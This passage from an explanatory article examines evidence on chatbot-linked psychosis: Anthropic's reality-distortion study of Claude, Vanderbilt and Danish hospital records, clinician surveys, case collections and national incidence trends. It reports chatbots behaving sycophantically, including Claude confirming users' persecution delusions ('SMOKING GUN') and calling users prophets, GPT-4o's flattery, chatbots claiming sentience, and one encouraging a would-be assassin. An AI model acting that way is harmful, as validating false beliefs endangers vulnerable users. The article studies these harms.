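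Sharma and colleagues tested both models. The first kept almost 90% of the conversations it should have kept, and more than 95% of the second model's ratings fell within one level of a human's rating. The second test is lenient for a count of severe cases, because a moderate conversation that Opus wrongly rates as severe still passes. If moderate conversations were ten times as common as severe ones, and Opus rated one in ten of them as severe, the count of severe cases would double. The narrow interval around 0.048% accounts for sampling error but not for rating errors like these.

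Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actualised distortion are probably too low, since people can act on a false belief without returning to tell Claude. This is a good reason to think they missed cases, though wrongly flagged conversations would make the figures too high.

Some of the severe conversations resemble the press reports of AI psychosis. In one group, users described surveillance and persecution over 30 to 50 or more exchanges, and Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof, with replies such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". In another, Claude agreed that users were prophets or divine beings. But across the moderate and severe conversations together, the most common subject was what someone else was thinking or feeling. A user who is told that a former partner is clearly a narcissist may form a false belief without being psychotic.

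The ratings depend on both the user's state of mind and Claude's replies. If a severely deluded user describes a plot and Claude gently disputes it, the conversation should count as having no reality distortion potential. OpenAI's method ought to flag that user. If Claude invents a fact for a healthy user, the conversation can count as severe.

Anthropic counted conversations, whereas OpenAI counted people, so one user who starts ten conversations about the same conspiracy can add ten to Anthropic's total. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe ones at Claude's rate, but converting this into a number of people requires knowing how the conversations are distributed among users. About 40% of the conversations with Claude concerned software development, where disempowerment of any kind is rare, so a chatbot that people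 use more for personal matters might have a higher rate. Anthropic's 0.076% is close to OpenAI's 0.07% only by coincidence, so the similarity is not evidence for either figure.

Sharma and colleagues made the kind of comparison over time that Adler wanted from OpenAI. Among conversations on which users left feedback, moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025, about when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The new models may have contributed, but a change in which users leave feedback could have produced the same rise.

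## Hospital records and clinicians' reports

A hospital record is better evidence that someone was psychotic than the conversations OpenAI and Anthropic searched, because psychiatrists examine their patients and the companies could not examine their users. But a chatbot appears in the record only if somebody brought it up and a clinician thought it worth writing down.

### Vanderbilt's 28 patients

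Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee noticed more patients arriving with delusions related to AI and checked the centre's records to see how common such delusions were, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). The resulting study, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026), covers progress notes from 1 December 2022, the day after ChatGPT's release, to 15 April 2026. The team kept notes that contained AI-related keywords and belonged to patients diagnosed with a psychotic disorder. Two raters then read the notes and discarded accidental matches. This left 73 of the 215,712 people who had received mental health care at the centre.

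The raters classified 28 of the 73 patients as having AI psychosis, meaning that their notes described chatbot use that worsened their psychosis. Another 28 had delusions involving AI but no documented chatbot use. The other 17 had used AI in ways unrelated to their illness, such as asking ChatGPT for recipes. The raters agreed on 86% of their classifications, and a third researcher settled the rest.

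Twenty-eight cases among 215,712 patients is 0.013%, or about 1 in 7,700. Bergson and colleagues describe this figure as conditional on a psychosis diagnosis. The 28 cases all had that diagnosis, but the 215,712 include everyone treated for depression, anxiety or anything else. They don't report how many of the 215,712 had a psychotic disorder. If 5% did, or about 10,800 people, the 28 would be 0.26% of them, twenty times the published figure.

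Twenty-four of the 28 cases date from after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, and Bergson and colleagues note that this model had a documented problem with sycophancy. However, the 23 months after the release make up more than half of the study period, and ChatGPT gained users throughout. The most sycophantic version was not released until April 2025, and clinicians who had read the press coverage that followed were probably more likely to ask about chatbots and record the answers.

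### What part the chatbot played

Bergson and colleagues sorted the 28 cases by four roles that a chatbot can play in psychosis. Matthew Flathers, Spencer Roux and John Torous had proposed these roles in *The Lancet Digital Health* earlier in 2026.

| Role | What the chatbot does | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Catalyst | Sets off new symptoms in a previously healthy person | 3 |
| Amplifier | Worsens existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas | 18 |
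| Coauthor | Develops a harmful story with the user over many exchanges | 0 |
| Object | Becomes the focus of the delusion | 6 |
| None of these | | 1 |

In his interview with Harvard University, Torous gave an example of a chatbot acting as a coauthor. It encouraged a British teenager who broke into Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill the Queen. Court records showed that the chatbot had backed his claim to be an assassin and helped him move from the idea to the act.

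The Vanderbilt raters may have classed no chatbot as a coauthor because progress notes summarise what a patient said in an appointment and rarely trace how a delusion grew over hundreds of messages. The doctors of the 26-year-old in San Francisco saw ChatGPT's part in her delusion only because they had the chat logs. The roles also overlap, and a rater could defend calling the chatbot in her case a catalyst, an amplifier or a coauthor. The Vanderbilt raters agreed on the role in 83% of cases.

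### Why most first episodes were not catalyst cases

Seventeen of the 28 patients (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, but the raters judged the chatbot to be a catalyst in only three cases. By their judgement, at least 14 patients were having a first episode that a chatbot had not set off.

The two findings are compatible because of how Bergson and colleagues defined a first episode. They counted an episode as a first episode if the treatment team recorded the AI use when the patient first came to psychiatric care with psychotic symptoms. By then the illness may have been developing for months, and a chatbot that made it worse during that time would be an amplifier. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a patient in a first episode whose heavy chatbot use clearly came later. He was 19 and believed that online media were sending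 him coded messages about a mission. After his diagnosis, when six weeks of medication had done little, his parents first reported that he was spending most evenings alone with an AI chatbot.

Most of the Vanderbilt patients had had psychiatric problems before. Of the 28, 25 had a history of psychiatric medication and 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital. Seventeen were in a first episode of psychosis, so at least five of them must have been hospitalized before, presumably for something else.

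First episodes were much rarer in the comparison groups, at 3 of the 17 patients with neutral AI use and 8 of the 28 whose delusions merely involved AI. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that people in early psychosis are vulnerable to chatbots because they are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. That is plausible, but doctors also look harder for a trigger when a patient becomes psychotic for the first time. If someone with twenty years of schizophrenia relapses, the illness is already a sufficient explanation, and doctors may not record any chatbot use.

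### Does 0.013% agree with OpenAI's figures?

Bergson and colleagues' figure of 0.013% doesn't agree with OpenAI's estimates, though they write that it "converges" with them. OpenAI's estimate of 0.07% of weekly users is more than five times as large, and the similar figure, 0.01%, is a share of messages, not people.

The periods differ too. Vanderbilt's percentage covers 40 months, whereas OpenAI's covers one week. Suppose that each of the 28 patients was unwell for eight weeks. On average, only one or two of them would have been ill in any given week of the study. As a share of 215,712 people, that is less than a hundredth of OpenAI's weekly figure. (The comparison is rough, because most of those people were not in treatment for the whole 40 months.)

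The OpenAI and Vanderbilt percentages would not confirm each other even if they were identical, because they measure different things in different populations. OpenAI looked for possible signs of psychosis or mania from any cause, while the Vanderbilt raters needed a note that chatbot use had made the illness worse. Psychosis is also far more common among people in psychiatric care than among ChatGPT users in general, so OpenAI's detector should flag far more than 0.07% of the Vanderbilt patients who use ChatGPT.

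### The Danish records

Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who had raised the possibility of chatbot-linked delusions in 2023, searched Danish hospital records with Sidse Godske Olsen and Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen for a study published in *Acta Psychiatrica Scandinavica*. According to Petrova (2026), in *AI and mental health*, the records contained more than ten million notes on nearly 54,000 patients of the Central Denmark Region's psychiatric services, written between September 2022 and June 2025. The researchers searched the notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings such as "ChatGBT", which they got by asking ChatGPT how people usually misspell its name.

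The search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of the researchers read the notes independently and agreed on 38 patients for whom chatbot use had potentially harmful consequences. The most common problem was worsened delusions, in 11 patients. Six cases involved suicidal thoughts or self-injury, and five others involved patients with eating disorders who used the chatbot to fixate on calories. The researchers also found 32 patients whose chatbot use seemed constructive, for instance to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

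Thirty-eight in 54,000 is 0.07%, which happens to match OpenAI's weekly percentage, but most of the 38 did not have worsened delusions. The 11 who did are 0.02%, or about 1 in 4,900. The researchers don't treat any of these figures as an incidence rate, because staff did not routinely ask patients about chatbots. The researchers found only the patients who mentioned a chatbot to someone who then wrote it down.

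The notes could miss most of the patients who used a chatbot. If only one in ten of the 54,000 patients did, there were 5,400 users, and the notes mention about 2% of them. Multiplying the 38 by 43 to correct for this would be wrong, because staff are more likely to record a chatbot that encourages paranoia than one that helps with everyday tasks. The search terms also missed notes that referred to other chatbots only by product name.

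Worrying entries became more frequent over the study period. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard attributes part of the increase to greater awareness among staff and says the study shows only "the tip of the iceberg". He may well be right that many cases are missing, but the records can't show how many. The researchers acknowledge that the records don't show whether the chatbots caused the deterioration.

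### What clinicians say they see

In January 2026 *The New York Times* published a survey of more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists about their patients' use of chatbots. Their reports were mostly negative, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (2026). In the previous year, a forensic psychiatrist in Sacramento had evaluated about 30 people facing violent felony charges, and thought that chatbots had intensified two of these people's delusions before the crimes. A psychologist at Vanderbilt reported seven patients in one year whose delusions had escalated after long conversations with AI, including some with no earlier mental illness.

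Seven cases is a lot for one psychologist, given that the search of Vanderbilt's records found 28 in 40 months, or about eight a year for the whole centre. The seven may be among the 28. If so, one psychologist saw many of the centre's cases, perhaps because of the kind of patients they treat. Otherwise, the search missed some cases.

Other specialists have seen almost no cases. Torous, who expected a wave of patients that never came, says his field generally agrees that people are not arriving at hospital saying "AI caused this". But people in the middle of a delusion seldom think that anything has made them ill, so few would say this even if a chatbot had caused their illness. In the University of Michigan Medical School's *AI and psychosis*, the psychiatrist Taylor says he has heard of cases in which a chatbot triggered psychosis but has not yet treated one. He has started asking his patients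 about their chatbot use.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. If 5% of Vanderbilt's patients had a psychotic disorder, a specialist treating 200 people with psychotic disorders would see a recorded case about once every six or seven years. Many good psychiatrists would have nothing to report even if the true rate were several times higher. A newspaper that asks clinicians for their experiences will mostly hear from those who have seen cases. Nobody can calculate a rate from the replies without knowing how many clinicians ignored the request and how many patients the clinicians treat.

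When a clinician sees heavy chatbot use and psychosis together, the chatbot use may be a symptom of the illness. In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, Karthik Sarma, a psychiatry resident at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), compares it to the behavior of one of his patients with bipolar disorder, who takes a lot of showers at the start of a manic episode.

### Collections of cases

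In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 reports from people who believed a chatbot had harmed them or someone close to them. A support group, the Human Line Project, had gathered the reports through its website between August 2025 and February 2026. Ninety-five people wrote about themselves and 90 about somebody else. Clinicians who read the reports found clear descriptions of delusions in 102, most often the belief that an AI was conscious. In about half of the 102, the chatbot had validated the beliefs.

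The group would have received some such reports whether a thousand people had been harmed or a million. The number of reports depends on how many people had heard of the group, recognised what had happened to them and were willing to fill in a form. Morrin and colleagues therefore say that their findings are not evidence of prevalence or cause. They could not verify any diagnosis, and for 29% of the reports their raters initially disagreed about whether delusions were present.

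The profile of the typical case depends on where researchers look. Among people who wrote about themselves, 55% reported an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, but only 8% had a diagnosis of a psychotic disorder. At Vanderbilt, 89% had a history of psychiatric medication. Hospitals attract people already in treatment, while an online support group can reach people who have never seen a psychiatrist. In the online reports that gave a month, the harm had mostly begun between April and September 2025. That timing fits the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, but people may also have been more likely to report recent harm, and the form went online in August.

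Chat logs provide much more detail about each person. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, obtained 391,562 messages from 19 users, some of whom had already appeared in the press. The users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and the chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy.

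Moore and colleagues left out logs that showed no delusions, so all 19 users in their sample had them. The sample has no logs from users who stayed well, so it can't be used to estimate how often chatbot users become deluded or to judge whether 80% is an unusual amount of sycophancy. The 19 users also can't simply be added to the 185 reports, because some of the logs came through the same support group and the same person could be in both collections.

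Sarma's group is inviting patients at UCSF's psychiatric clinics to share their chat logs, whether or not they blame a chatbot for anything. It will compare the logs with what it knows about the patients' mental health. The logs could help with the "chicken and egg" problem that Sarma describes in UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, because they show when delusional ideas first appeared and what the chatbot had said by then.

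### Would an effect show up in national figures?

Overall figures for psychosis include every diagnosis, whatever the cause, so they don't depend on patients mentioning chatbots. If chatbots make enough people ill, the total should rise.

A small effect would be hard to detect. Scott Alexander's strict rate of 1 in 100,000 people a year would add about 4% to the pooled base rate of 26.6 per 100,000. A country with 10 million adults would normally have about 2,660 new cases a year, and chatbots would add 100 at that rate. Chance alone would produce an increase that large from one year to the next about one time in twelve. In a country with 100 million adults, an extra 1,000 cases would be too many to attribute to chance, but they could still be due to other changes, such as in drug use, migration, access to care or the way doctors record diagnoses.

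Diagnoses of psychotic disorders were already rising among young people in Ontario, Canada, before chatbots arrived. Daniel Myran and colleagues followed more than 12 million people there and found that new diagnoses among those aged 14 to 20 rose by 60% between 1997 and 2023 (HealthDay, *Incidence of psychotic disorders higher in more recent birth cohorts*, 2026). Among people aged 21 to 50, the rate was stable or fell. McDonald's *Psychosis rates may be climbing among younger generations* gives the younger group's rate in the 1990s as 62.5 per 100,000, so by 2023 it was about 100. One extra case per 100,000 would raise the 2023 rate by 1%, and the existing trend produced a rise of that size roughly every seven months.

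Chatbots can't explain most of this rise. According to the University of Ottawa, people born in 1990 to 1994 were 74% more likely to have received a diagnosis by the age of 20 than those born in 1975 to 1979. The youngest of the later group turned 20 in 2014, eight years before ChatGPT's release. The Ontario data end in 2023, well before the reports of spring 2025, and no published study of trends appears to have tested whether chatbots had an effect.

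Data for 2025 and 2026 could still rule out a large effect. If everyone in Alexander's loose estimate of 1 in 10,000 had developed a new psychotic illness, new cases would have risen by 38%, which would almost certainly show up in a national register. But many of his cases were people who were already ill or had only become eccentric, and neither group would appear among new diagnoses.

Sarma also raises the possibility that a chatbot brings on an episode earlier than it would otherwise have happened. New diagnoses would then rise for a while and fall back, without more people becoming ill in the long run. Relapses among existing patients would appear in hospital admissions instead, but admissions also depend on how many beds are available and how readily doctors admit people.
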